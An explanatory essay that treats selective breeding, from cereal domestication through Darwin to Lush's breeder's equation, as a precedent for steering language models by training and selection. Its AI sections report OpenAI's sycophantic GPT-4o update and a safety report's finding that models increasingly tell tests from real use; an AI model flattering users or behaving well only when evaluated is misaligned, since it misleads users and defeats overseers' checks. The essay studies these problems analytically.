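# Selective breeding as a precedent for steering AI systems without understanding how they work

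## Selection as a way of steering

Selective breeding is the practice of choosing which plants or animals will produce the next generation. A farmer does this by keeping seed from the best tomato plants and selling the fruit of the rest. The companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something similar. They have a model write answers, score the answers, and adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The farmer cannot explain what inside a plant makes its fruit sweet, and the developer can only partly explain what inside a model makes its answers good. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard University, drew the comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025). You can water a tomato plant and weed around it, he said, "but how on earth does that tomato plant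 work?"

AI developers readily admit that they don't understand how their models work. AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that developers do not design a model's specific behaviours so much as grow them. Amodei's claim is plausible for bridges and aircraft but much less so for farming, where people changed crops and livestock in directions of their own choosing long before anyone had a theory of heredity. A commenter in the forum discussion *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* puts cultivated plant varieties and most pharmaceutical drugs in the same class as trained models, as engineered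 things whose makers have no straightforward explanation for why they behave as they do.

If selective breeding is a precedent for steering AI systems by selection, then breeders' results are evidence about how well such steering works. Breeders got much of what they wanted, along with other things they had not sought. The question is how far their record supports confidence in this approach, and where it gives reason for caution. Whether such steering counts as control is a separate question that depends on what control requires.

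### What selection needs

Selection needs variation, since a farmer whose plants are all alike has nothing to choose between. It also needs a selection criterion, the measurement by which the selector keeps or discards candidates, such as taste, weight, or a mark out of ten. Finally, whatever the selector keeps must shape the next candidates, which in farming happens through inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of the matching conditions for selection in nature: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents.

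*Extending Darwin's Analogy* (Cleveland and Soleri, 2007) separates the act of picking plants from the inherited change that may or may not follow. If a farmer picks the largest fruits, but they grew large only because they were in the richest corner of the field, their seed will produce ordinary plants. The paper also mentions research on Mayan migrants from Guatemala to the United States, which showed that leg length in proportion to the body, a trait once supposed to be genetic, responds strongly to living conditions. Cleveland and Soleri argue that small-scale farmers often select seed without changing the crop over the generations, and still find the selection useful for producing and using that crop.

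Selection can fail to change a population even when the criterion is good and the trait is inherited. The philosopher Samir Okasha, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a population in which some parents with a given trait have many offspring that do not resemble them, while others with the same trait have only a few offspring, which do. The trait goes with having more offspring, and offspring on the whole resemble their parents, yet the population may stay the same. A breeder therefore needs the plants that contribute the most seed to be the ones whose offspring resemble them.

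Selection can also keep a population from changing. A seed grower who pulls out every odd-looking plant each season is selecting hard to keep the variety as it is. If the grower stops, the variety may drift, even if nobody starts selecting for anything new.

### What a selector may know

A selector can have knowledge of three kinds, and can have one without the others.

Practical knowledge is knowing which choices tend to give which results. A farmer who knows that seed from sweet fruit usually gives sweet fruit has this kind of knowledge, and AI developers have a lot of it. *Why does gradient descent matter?* describes how they acquire it. The piece is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn against building superintelligent AI. In its account, engineers change the code that grows a model, look at the results, compare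 notes with their peers, and build up a stock of tricks that make models more capable. They may go for months without looking at any of the numbers inside the model.

Statistical knowledge consists of figures used to predict the size of a result. A dairy breeder with good records can estimate before mating how much more milk the next generation of cows will give. The estimate depends on how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average and on what share of such an advantage parents pass on. The breeder can make it without knowing about any particular gene.

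Knowing the mechanism means knowing the inner causes that produce a trait or behaviour, such as genes and development in an animal or computations in a neural network. Engineers fully understood some older software in this way. Like a neural network, Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, ran on a large collection of numbers, but according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* its engineers could have stated exactly what each number meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do.

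Nobody can do that for a language model, though researchers in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, have found pieces. The same supplement describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce, in which a small model had answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The researchers found that several of the internal components most active as the model handled the question normally respond to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the components for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. A breeder who works by eye cannot find and remove an inner cause in this way.

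People judge the importance of such findings differently, though optimists and pessimists both describe an unfinished science. Yudkowsky and Soares, who were arguing a case in 2025, put the field's understanding at less than a thousandth of what Deep Blue's builders knew, but they admit they did not calculate the figure. That same year, Wattenberg thought the field was "well ahead of where we were five years ago". By September 2026, as Axios reported, every leading AI company had a team working on the problem, but Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was warning that audits of models were becoming very hard and would need new techniques, including interpretability.

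Developers can read out every number in their models and record the activity of every component, but as *Quanta Magazine* points out, this does not explain how the models work. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares it to using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The physics is true, but the person who asked wanted to hear about gears. Even an explanation of the gears would not automatically enable anyone to rearrange them.

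### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns text, represented as numbers, into a prediction of what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Large models have billions or even trillions of weights. No one knows in advance which values would be good, so developers start with random ones.

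They then give the model an enormous amount of text and train it to predict the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the correct word a little more probable. The algorithm needs a single number that measures how badly the model did and responds to small improvements. A chapter from Manning, a publisher of technical books, explains that a count of right and wrong answers doesn't work because it changes only in whole steps, so a tiny change to a weight usually leaves it the same. A smoother score changes even when the correct word's probability rises only from 2% to 3%.

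The simplest way to improve such a score would be trial and error. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* gives the example of a noughts and crosses program that starts with a random strategy, changes a few moves at random, keeps the new strategy if it beats the old one, and repeats. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train language models, replaces the random guess with a calculation. The algorithm works out whether a slight increase or decrease in each of the model's billions of weights would improve the score, then moves all the weights a small distance in the directions that help. After trillions of these small adjustments, the model can produce fluent prose, although its developers never decided what any one weight was for.

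This stage, which developers call pretraining, produces a base model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it by running the same kind of procedure on a much smaller collection of examples of the behaviour they want, which the model learns to imitate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as ideal responses written by people or existing models.

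In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, and assigns each one a score, called a reward. The model needs no example answer to copy. Training adjusts its weights to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. OpenAI combines several sources of reward, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and says that how much each one counts shapes the model's final behaviour.

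The different responses to one prompt provide the variation that selection requires, the reward is the selection criterion, and the change in the weights carries the result forward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat a model's possible outputs as a population. In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they found that training made a trait more common if it tended to accompany good answers, even though the reward did not depend on it. Training could not do this where none of the possible answers had the trait, just as a farmer cannot select for a colour that no plant in the field has.

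In practice, developers repeat and combine these stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, lists three phases of training for the base model. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers), and finally reinforcement learning.

The last step is to choose among finished versions. According to OpenAI's account of its practice in 2025, the company tried many small changes separately, combined the promising ones into a candidate, and put the candidate through standard tests, safety checks and hands-on use by experts. A candidate that passed went into an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. Because the groups are random, they are alike on average, so a clear difference in, say, thumbs-up ratings very probably comes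 from the version. The test shows which version did better on the chosen measure and by how much, but not why. Unlike the dairy breeder's estimate, it gives a figure only once the new version exists.

The last of these steps is the most like breeding, because the developer keeps or discards a whole candidate. Reinforcement learning is somewhat less like it, and pretraining less still, because there is only one model and a calculation directs each change. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts this precision as an advantage over the breeder, who has to wait for a useful variation to appear. This point is part of an ongoing dispute over the comparison. But at every stage people choose the score and the material, and the mechanism is whatever happened to do well under those choices.

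### What the selector aims at, and what else changes

The target trait is the trait a selector means to change, such as sweetness for a gardener who saves seed from the sweetest tomatoes. The selection criterion is narrower, perhaps the taste of one fruit from each plant on one afternoon in August. A plant may do well on it through luck or a sunny position.

Selecting for one trait can also change another, which breeders call a correlated response. Sweet tomatoes are often small, so a gardener who selects for sweetness may end up with smaller fruit after several seasons without ever having considered size. Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiker traits" for traits in language models that the reward does not target but that training raises or lowers because they are correlated with rewarded outputs.

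An unwanted change can also come from the selection criterion itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and it withdrew the update within days. The standard tests had looked good, and users in the A/B test had seemed to like the model. The company launched it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", much as a seed grower's weeding keeps a variety stable. It also acknowledges that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. If so, flattery was part of what the ratings measured, rather than a separate trait correlated with it. This was an early assessment, so the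 exact cause remains uncertain. A selector can respond to a correlated trait by measuring that trait as well, but a criterion that rewards the wrong thing needs to be replaced or outweighed.

Plants selected under one set of conditions may not do well under others. A gardener who has selected tomatoes in a greenhouse for years may give seed to a neighbour, who plants it outdoors and loses the crop in a wet summer. Farming has the same problem on a large scale. Cleveland and Soleri describe how professional plant breeders concentrated on varieties for good land under intensive management, while many farmers on poorer land kept growing their traditional varieties.

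The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" for language models, in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. Part of this gap is the gardener's problem again, since no set of tests covers everything that users will ask. Another part does not arise with tomato plants, which do not grow differently because someone is judging them. The same report finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a developer who selects on test results may be selecting for good behaviour in tests rather than in real use. Adding more tests of the same recognisable kind would not reveal the difference.

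## Breeding before any theory of heredity, to 1859

The people who first domesticated wheat and barley, in south-west Asia some ten thousand years ago, may not have chosen among plants at all, unlike a gardener who saves seed from the sweetest tomatoes. They harvested grain, ate most of it and sowed the rest, and over many generations the crops lost the ability to survive without people.

### How harvesting changed wild cereals

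When an ear of wild wheat ripens, it breaks from the top down into spikelets. These small, arrow-shaped units carry the grain and work their way into the soil, where birds and rodents are less likely to find them. An ear of domesticated wheat stays whole until someone threshes it. This suits a farmer, but in the wild such a plant leaves hardly any offspring, because its grain stays on the stalk, where birds eat it.

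Hillman and Davies (1991), in *Proporcions de domesticacio mesurables en blats i ordis silvestres en conreus primitius*, explain how plants of this kind could still take over a field. They estimate that in wild einkorn, an early wheat, a chance mutation gives one plant in two to four million a tough ear. If early farmers sowed 200 spikelets per square metre, one such plant could appear each season in every hectare or two of crop. A family that got a quarter of its food energy from grain would have needed 0.3 to 3 hectares, so most communities would have had a tough-eared plant within a few years. They would not have noticed it, because wild einkorn ripens unevenly and the tough ear would have been among thousands of unripe ears that were also whole.

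How the plants changed next depended on how people harvested them. Cutting a half-ripe field with sickles shakes many loose spikelets off the brittle ears, while the tough ears keep all of theirs. The harvest therefore contains a higher share of tough-eared grain than the field did, and if the farmers sow some of it on fresh ground, the next crop starts from that higher share. Pulling the plants up by the roots has the same effect. Beating the ears over a basket does the opposite, because the ripe brittle spikelets drop in and the tough ears stay on their stalks. In historical accounts, most hunter-gatherers who lived on wild seeds preferred beating, which takes the least effort. A community that harvested this way could have farmed for centuries without domesticating the plant.

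Hillman and Davies measured the difference in 1974 on dense stands of wild einkorn in Turkey. They recovered on average 43% of the spikelets from brittle ears with a sickle and 44% by uprooting the plants. They recovered nearly all the spikelets from tough ears by either method, but almost none by beating. They call the results preliminary. They made few repeat measurements for the tough ears, and they used cultivated emmer, another early wheat, for these because tough-eared einkorn was too rare to find in the wild.

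Taken at face value, the sickle figures imply very fast change. If each harvest keeps all the grain from tough-eared plants and 43% of the grain from brittle-eared ones, the ratio of tough to brittle is multiplied by 1/0.43, or about 2.3, every year. Starting from one plant in three million, tough-eared plants would make up half the crop after about eighteen harvests. This assumes the farmers sow fresh ground each year with seed from the previous year's new field. On an old plot, fallen spikelets from brittle ears sow themselves and can swamp the few tough-eared plants.

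### How long it took

Archaeological evidence suggests that domestication took much longer than the 20 to 200 years researchers expected from calculations of this kind. Wild spikelets break off cleanly and leave a smooth scar, while threshing tears a tough ear apart and leaves a rough scar, so archaeologists can count the two kinds in charred remains of different ages. Allaby, Stevens and colleagues (2017), in *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication*, find that the change took about 3,000 years in wheat and barley. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025), in *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, date it to 9080 to 6200 BC for barley, 9725 to 6660 BC for einkorn and 5700 to 3500 BC for rice. *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* puts the turning point for rice earlier, with tough plants already dominant at one Chinese site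 7,000 years ago, but also describes a long process.

Allaby and colleagues express the pace as a selection coefficient, the proportional advantage of one type over another in each generation. In the Turkish sickle harvest, brittle plants fell 57% short of tough ones, a coefficient of 0.57. For early rice, the estimate is about 0.001 before 5500 BC and a little over 0.003 between 5000 and 4500 BC. At 0.003, tough-eared plants left about 1,003 offspring for every 1,000 left by the same number of brittle plants, a difference no farmer could have seen.

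The experiment and the excavations need not conflict. The Turkish plots show what consistent use of the sickle could have done, but the excavated remains suggest that early farmers seldom used it that consistently. Allaby and colleagues suggest that these farmers left fields fallow, varied their harvesting methods and added wild grain to their stores, each of which would have weakened or reversed the selection.

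In *When half is more than the whole*, Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022) doubt that the scars can show how fast people domesticated emmer. Emmer has two versions of the gene that makes the ear brittle, and if a plant has lost only one, its ear shatters at the top and holds together at the bottom. A single ear can leave both smooth and rough scars, in proportions that depend on how late in the season people harvested it. Peleg and colleagues found such ears in wild emmer in Israel and think that hunter-gatherers could have seen their value. That would fit a rival account in which people who knew their plants well domesticated them quickly and on purpose.

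The objection is strongest for emmer. In barley, the loss of a single gene is enough to make the ear tough, although some crosses give intermediate ears. Both barley and rice show the same slow rise. The evidence therefore supports the slow pace better than it supports the absence of intention, since a scar on a charred spikelet cannot show what the farmer intended. Whether or not farmers intended the change, they did not know why some ears held together.

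### Weeds that passed inspection

Farmers also changed plants they were trying to get rid of. Barnyard grass grows in rice fields, and people weeding by hand pull up the plants they recognise. Those that look most like rice survive and set seed. After enough seasons, the field contains barnyard grass that is hard to tell from rice. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives this as a classic case of crop mimicry, along with false flax, a weed that has come to match cultivated flax in appearance, ripening time and seed size. *Echinochloa crus-galli genome analysis provides insight into its adaptation and invasiveness*, a study of barnyard grass, likewise describes farm weeds as products of both natural selection and unintended human selection.

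The match in seed size probably comes from how farmers clean the grain after threshing. They winnow it by tossing it in the air so that the wind carries off the chaff and the lighter seeds, and they may then sieve out whatever is too small. A weed seed of about the same size and weight as the crop's stays in the grain, and the farmer sows it the next year.

In these cases the selection criterion is whether a plant or seed looks or behaves like the crop when someone checks it. The farmer wants a field free of weeds, but a weed can pass the check and still take the crop's light, water and nutrients. Stricter weeding does not necessarily solve the problem, since it removes the poor mimics and leaves the good ones. The plants need not intend any of this, or react to being checked the way a language model that recognises a test does. Barnyard grass looks like rice all the time because weeders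 removed the plants that looked less like rice.

A weed can also get its resemblance to a crop from the crop itself. *Genomic divergence during feralization reveals both conserved and distinct mechanisms* reports that some weedy rice in Japan has acquired genes by crossing with cultivated rice. Some of these genes make the weed shorter and so more like the crop. Others, unexpectedly, make its seeds dormant, which helps it persist in the soil.

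Rye was a weed before it became a crop. Fuller and colleagues retell the account of the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who saw in Afghanistan and Soviet Central Asia that rye was a weed among winter wheat at lower altitudes, competed more strongly higher up, and was the only crop above the limit where wheat would grow. He concluded that farmers had spread rye by accident until, in places too harsh for wheat, they began to grow it deliberately.

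Rye is thought to have reached Europe as a weed more than 6,000 years ago. Winnowing probably helped it to stay among the wheat but may not explain the size of its grain. European finds show the grains becoming markedly broader only in the first millennium BC. Fuller and colleagues estimate that the change was then two to six times as fast as in wheat and barley, and infer that farmers who already knew how to grow cereals were by then choosing larger grains deliberately. The older finds are few, and some rye once thought to be from the Stone Age has turned out to be medieval.

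### Bakewell's sheep and cattle

By the eighteenth century, some English breeders could state their goals. The best known was Robert Bakewell (1725–1795), a tenant farmer at Dishley in Leicestershire. He wanted sheep and cattle that fattened young, with little bone and most of their weight in the most expensive joints. He was secretive about his methods, and much of what historians know about them comes from visitors and other breeders.

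Bakewell mated close relatives, including parents with their offspring, at a time when many farmers feared that this would weaken their stock. Because relatives share much of their heredity, his animals became more alike and their young more predictable. The practice also made animals more likely to inherit the same hidden defect from both parents.

Bakewell hired out his rams by the season instead of selling them. This brought in a good deal of money and let him see how each ram's lambs turned out in other people's flocks. A ram may look splendid only because it has grazed on rich pasture. But if its lambs from many different ewes on several farms are better than other rams' lambs, the most likely reason is something the ram passes on. Bakewell could then use that ram on his own ewes without knowing what it passed on or how.

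Breeders' ideas on that point were often wrong. Many believed that animals inherit the effects of their parents' habits. Even Charles Darwin, in *On the Origin of Species By Means of Natural Selection* (1859), attributed the large inherited udders of cows and goats in some countries to regular milking. He also thought domestic animals probably have drooping ears because they are seldom alarmed and so rarely use their ear muscles.

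Another common belief was that the heredity of two parents blends in their offspring, as two paints do. Darwin wrote that the "foreign blood" from a cross lessens with each generation. But his own pigeons did not fit this belief well. He crossed white fantails with black barbs, then crossed their mottled brown and black offspring with each other. One of the grandchildren was blue, with the white rump and black wing bars of the wild rock pigeon. Darwin explained this as a return to ancestral characters, but he admitted that the laws of inheritance were "quite unknown".

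Breeders' mistakes about heredity often did little harm. A farmer who thought that milking enlarged the udders of the next generation, and who bred from the best milkers, still got better milkers, because the improvement came from his choice of parents. A false theory did more harm when it led breeders to try something that could not succeed. If heredity blended, crossing two very different breeds should give a stable breed halfway between them. Sir John Sebright, one of the most skilful breeders of the time, tried to make one and failed. Darwin noted that the first generation of such a cross is fairly uniform, but that after several generations of breeding the crosses together "hardly two of them will be alike".

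### Darwin on methodical and unconscious selection

Darwin opened the *Origin* with domestic breeds because they showed how much change selection could accumulate. He called selection methodical when breeders had a distinct object in view, such as a new strain better than any in the country. He called it unconscious when people tried to own and breed from the best animals without meaning to alter the breed. For example, a man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and later breeds from the best of his own. Darwin argued that this would change any breed over centuries. The owner chooses his dogs deliberately and is unaware only of how his choices will change the breed, whereas people harvesting cereals need not have picked out individual plants at all.

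Darwin thought that much of what people value in domestic species came about in this way, with each owner choosing whatever seemed best at the time and nobody planning the eventual result. Roman gardeners grew the best pears they could find, which were poor by Pliny's description, and had no idea what fruit later Europeans would eat. The fantail pigeon has thirty or even forty tail feathers, where most pigeons have twelve or fourteen. Darwin wrote that the first person to favour a bird with a slightly larger tail "never dreamed what the descendants of that pigeon would become".

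Darwin's most telling example concerns Bakewell's sheep. Two breeders, Buckley and Burgess, had each kept a flock of pure Bakewell stock for more than fifty years. The agricultural writer William Youatt reported that nobody suspected either of bringing in other blood, yet the two flocks looked like different varieties. Darwin wrote that neither owner could have expected or even wished for this result. He attributed it to unconscious selection, though chance differences in which animals bred may also have played a part. Youatt gave his impression without measurements, but if he was right, two careful breeders who started with the same stock could not keep their flocks alike.

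Darwin relied largely on the word of expert breeders for his evidence of methodical selection. Sebright used to say that he could produce any given feather in a pigeon in three years, but that the head and beak would take him six. In Saxony, men who selected merino sheep for a living put each animal on a table and studied it three times, months apart, before deciding which to breed from. Darwin also used evidence from common garden plants, which did not depend on breeders' testimony. Varieties of cabbage differ greatly in their leaves but hardly at all in their flowers, while varieties of heartsease, a kind of pansy grown for its flowers, differ in their flowers but have similar leaves. The differences fall on the part people value too regularly for selection to have changed the plants at random.

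Darwin thought that a breeder who keeps selecting one peculiarity "will almost certainly unconsciously modify other parts of the structure", through what he called correlation of growth. He reported that hairless dogs have imperfect teeth and that pigeons with feathered feet have skin between their outer toes. Pigeons with shorter beaks also have smaller feet, so a fancier who selects only for the beak changes the feet as well. Some of these links were visible only in particular circumstances. White sheep and pigs, for instance, react differently from coloured ones to certain plant poisons, so a farmer who preferred white animals might learn of the difference only when they ate one of those plants.

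Darwin took many of these examples from other writers and from breeders, and some of them are overstated. He wrote that cats with blue eyes are "invariably deaf", but deafness is common mainly in white cats with blue eyes, and not all of those are deaf. He could list traits that went together but could not measure how closely they did, which breeders learned to do only with the statistics of the following century. He also had no experiment in which someone selected for one trait alone and recorded what else changed, as researchers later did with foxes. He remarked that people can hardly select for anything that is not visible from outside and rarely care about what is internal. A change in an internal organ could therefore go unnoticed as long as the animal looked right.

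### How reliable breeding was

Breeders who judged sheep by their looks and their lambs could change the animals' size, shape and how fast they fattened within one working life. Darwin took the enormous prices paid for English animals with good pedigrees as proof of what breeders had achieved. Prices are weak evidence, however, because they reflect what buyers wanted and expected. A ram that earns a high fee may sire fat lambs, yet his daughters may rear few lambs of their own.

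Bakewell's improved Longhorn cattle fattened well, but contemporary critics said that they gave less milk than the older type and bred less freely. These critics were farmers, some of them his competitors, and nobody kept the milk and calving records that would have settled the matter. If the losses were real, they had several possible causes. Selecting for early fattening may itself have reduced milk, inbreeding can lower fertility whatever the breeder selects for, and very fat animals often breed poorly even when nothing is wrong with their heredity. Bakewell could have corrected overfatness by feeding his cattle less, but the other problems would have required choosing different parents. A breeder who judged by the carcass had little means of telling which cause was responsible.

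Darwin's account of what breeding requires implies that many attempts failed. He thought that not one man in a thousand had the eye and judgement to become an eminent breeder, and that anyone who lacked them or the necessary perseverance would "assuredly fail". Breeders also needed many animals and control over which ones mated. Darwin quotes an agricultural writer who said that sheep in parts of Yorkshire could never be improved, because they belonged mostly to poor people who kept them in small lots. An owner with few animals has to breed from nearly all of them. Darwin thought Britain had hardly any distinct breeds of cat because cats roam at night and choose their own mates.

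Breeders could not practise selection on many species because the animals would not breed reliably in captivity. Darwin observed that taming an animal is easy, but few things are harder than getting it to breed freely in confinement. Captive birds of prey hardly ever laid fertile eggs, and some tamed animals did not breed even though they were healthy and lived long. Darwin argued that other species would vary as much as domesticated ones if people could get them to breed for as many generations. That condition excludes a large part of the animal kingdom, and the successes of sheep and pigeon breeders do not show what selection could have done with the excluded species.

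People also gave up on plants they had begun to change. Fuller and colleagues describe early rye in Syria whose grains grew about 13% broader over some 700 years. More than 9,000 years ago, some of this rye had stopped shattering, or shedding its grain when ripe. It never spread widely, and farmers very probably stopped growing it thousands of years before rye became a crop in Europe. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* argues that people at Ohalo II, a 23,000-year-old site in Israel, tried growing cereals on a small scale, with no sign that anyone continued. Part of the evidence is an unusual number of rough scars where the ears broke apart, which half-brittle ears might also explain.

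*Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication* lists many other species that people may have cultivated in prehistory and later dropped. People in eastern North America did domesticate little barley, which is no longer a crop. Farmers can abandon a useful plant when a better one arrives, so its disappearance does not show that selection failed. For most of the others, nobody can tell whether selection failed or people lost interest.

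The breeds and crops that Darwin could examine were the ones that had survived, so anyone who judges selection by them will overrate it. This is survivorship bias, the error of estimating how often something works from a sample that leaves out the failures. A success rate requires a count of failed attempts, which nobody made, so better records of the surviving breeds would not remove the bias. Even for the successes, Darwin thought the chance "infinitely small" that anyone had recorded such slow changes. The breeding record before 1859 therefore shows that people ignorant of heredity could produce large changes in directions they wanted, but not how often those who tried succeeded.

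## Statistical breeding, 1900 to the 1950s

In 1900 three botanists drew attention to experiments on peas that Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno, had published in 1866 to little notice. Mendel had concluded that a plant inherits one copy of each hereditary factor, or gene, from each parent, and that the two copies do not blend. A pea with one gene for purple flowers and one for white has purple flowers, but if it fertilises itself, about a quarter of its offspring have white ones. This explains why Sebright could not make a stable breed by crossing two very different ones. The first generation all inherit one set of genes from each breed and look much alike, but their offspring inherit different mixtures of the two.

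Mendel's laws were less useful to a farmer who wanted more milk. Pea flowers are either purple or white, but milk yield varies continuously and depends on feeding, weather and illness as well as on genes. The American geneticist Jay Lush first came across genetics around 1914. According to Lohmann Information's *Jay Lush*, he recalled that agricultural colleges then taught two principles of animal breeding, that like produces like and that "like does not always produce like".

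### Many genes of tiny effect

The English statistician Ronald Fisher reconciled Mendel's genes with smoothly varying traits, such as height, in a 1918 paper, *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*. If many genes each add or subtract a little height, most people end up near the middle and few at the extremes, just as a hundred coin tosses usually give close to fifty heads. This produces the bell-shaped curve that people's heights roughly follow. Fisher calculated how closely relatives should resemble one another if traits were inherited this way, and his results fitted measurements from human families.

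Fisher's paper also introduced the variance, the average squared distance of individuals from the population's average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical distance from the average. The variances due to independent causes add up, so a breeder can divide the variance in milk yield into a part due to genes and a part due to everything else, without identifying any of the genes. Cows with the same father but different mothers inherit some of the same genes. The more alike their yields are, compared with those of unrelated cows under the same conditions, the larger the genetic part must be.

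The breeder can ignore individual genes for much the same reason that an insurer can ignore individual drivers. The insurer cannot tell who will crash next year, but can predict the total cost of claims from a large number of drivers. Likewise, high-yielding cows tend to carry slightly more of the helpful versions of a great many genes. Nobody can tell which ones a particular cow carries, but the average yield of her offspring depends on the total.

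Statistical breeding works only on genetic effects that add up. Some do not, because one copy of a gene can mask the other (dominance) or because a gene's effect can depend on which other genes the animal has (epistasis). Each parent passes on one copy of each gene and reshuffles the combinations, so a cow whose high yield depends on a lucky combination will not reliably pass that yield on. A breeder therefore wants to know an animal's breeding value, which is the sum of the gene effects it can pass on individually.

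### The breeder's equation

Lush, who taught at Iowa State College from 1930 to 1966, made this theory usable on farms. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Jay Laurence Lush* (2024), he describes most of his discoveries as small ones that grew out of practical problems. The 1945 edition of his textbook, *Animal Breeding Plans*, contains the rule that later geneticists named the breeder's equation.

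The rule starts from a cow's record, measured as a difference from the herd average. This difference is the sum of her breeding value and everything else, including feeding, luck and gene combinations. Heritability, written h², is the share of the differences in a trait that parents pass on additively to offspring. It is calculated as the variance of breeding values divided by the variance of the records. If h² is 0.30 and a cow gives 1,000 kg more milk than average, the best estimate is that 300 kg of her advantage lies in her breeding value. The 0.30 applies to differences between cows, and does not mean that genes produce 30% of a cow's milk.

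Now suppose that the chosen parents exceed the herd's average by S, which breeders call the selection differential. On average, their breeding values exceed the herd's by h²S. Each parent passes on half of its genes, so a calf's expected breeding value is the average of its parents' breeding values, which is again h²S above the herd's. The calf does not inherit its parents' good pasture. If it grows up under the same conditions as the old herd, the expected improvement R, called the response, is therefore

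R = h²S.

The size of S depends on how strictly the breeder selects and on how much the animals differ. If σP is the standard deviation of the records and i, the selection intensity, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average, then S = iσP and

R = i h² σP.

For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, breeding from the best 20% gives a selection intensity (i) of about 1.4. In an invented dairy herd where milk yield has a heritability of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1,000 kg, the yield rises by 1.4 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 420 kg a generation. The calculation assumes that the farmer can select bulls and cows equally strictly on their own records. In practice, because bulls give no milk, breeders judge them by their daughters, as Bakewell judged rams by their lambs.

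A small change at each gene is enough for this to happen. Suppose that 1,000 genes affect milk yield equally, and that at each gene half of the copies in the herd are a version that adds about 24.5 kg. These figures give the heritability in the example. Selecting the best fifth of the herd raises the share of the helpful version only from 50% to about 50.9%. But each cow has two copies of each gene, or 2,000 in all, so the small increases add up to 420 kg. Both versions of every gene remain nearly equally common, so the next generation gives the breeder almost as much variation to select from as the last. If a single gene caused all the variation, selection would soon use it up.

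Lush also found ways to predict breeding values better. Lohmann Information describes a 1947 paper in which he asked how much attention a farmer should pay to littermates when choosing pigs for breeding. A pig's brothers and sisters share many of its genes but experience different chance events, so their records help to separate its heredity from its circumstances. Breeders also had to separate the two to judge how much their past selection had achieved. In Iowa State's herd of Holstein cows, butterfat production over eight months of milking rose by 2.7 kg a year between 1938 and 1949. After correcting for changes in conditions, Lush attributed only 1.1 kg a year, less than half the increase, to genetic improvement.

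### Predicting a side effect

The same reasoning predicts what happens to a trait that the breeder ignores. In the invented herd, the farmer selects for milk and ignores the calving interval, the time between one calf and the next. The interval is longer when cows are slow to conceive. Its standard deviation is 30 days, and its heritability is only 0.04 because most of the differences come from causes other than breeding values.

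The genetic correlation, rG, measures how closely the inherited parts of two traits vary together, on a scale from -1 to 1. It may arise because some genes affect both traits, or because genes for the two traits lie close together on a chromosome and parents tend to pass them on together. The breeder can estimate it from relatives, for instance by checking whether bulls whose daughters give a lot of milk also have daughters with long calving intervals. In this herd it is 0.3, so cows with higher breeding values for milk also tend to have breeding values for somewhat longer calving intervals.

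If X is the trait under selection and Y the other trait, the correlated response in Y is

CR = i hX hY rG σPY.

Here i is again the selection intensity, hX and hY are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σPY is the standard deviation of the records for Y. Selecting for milk raises breeding values for milk by i × hX = 1.4 × 0.55 = 0.77 standard deviations. Because the genetic correlation is 0.3, breeding values for the interval rise by 0.3 × 0.77 = 0.23 of their own standard deviation. That standard deviation is hY × σPY = 0.2 × 30 = 6 days, so the interval lengthens by 0.23 × 6, or about 1.4 days, per generation.

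A farmer would have great trouble seeing this. Even if feeding and weather stayed the same, the farmer would need records from about 3,800 cows in each of two successive generations for a difference of 1.4 days to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. After ten generations at the same rate, which would take around half a century, the interval would be about 14 days longer, and records from about 40 cows at each end of the period would be enough.

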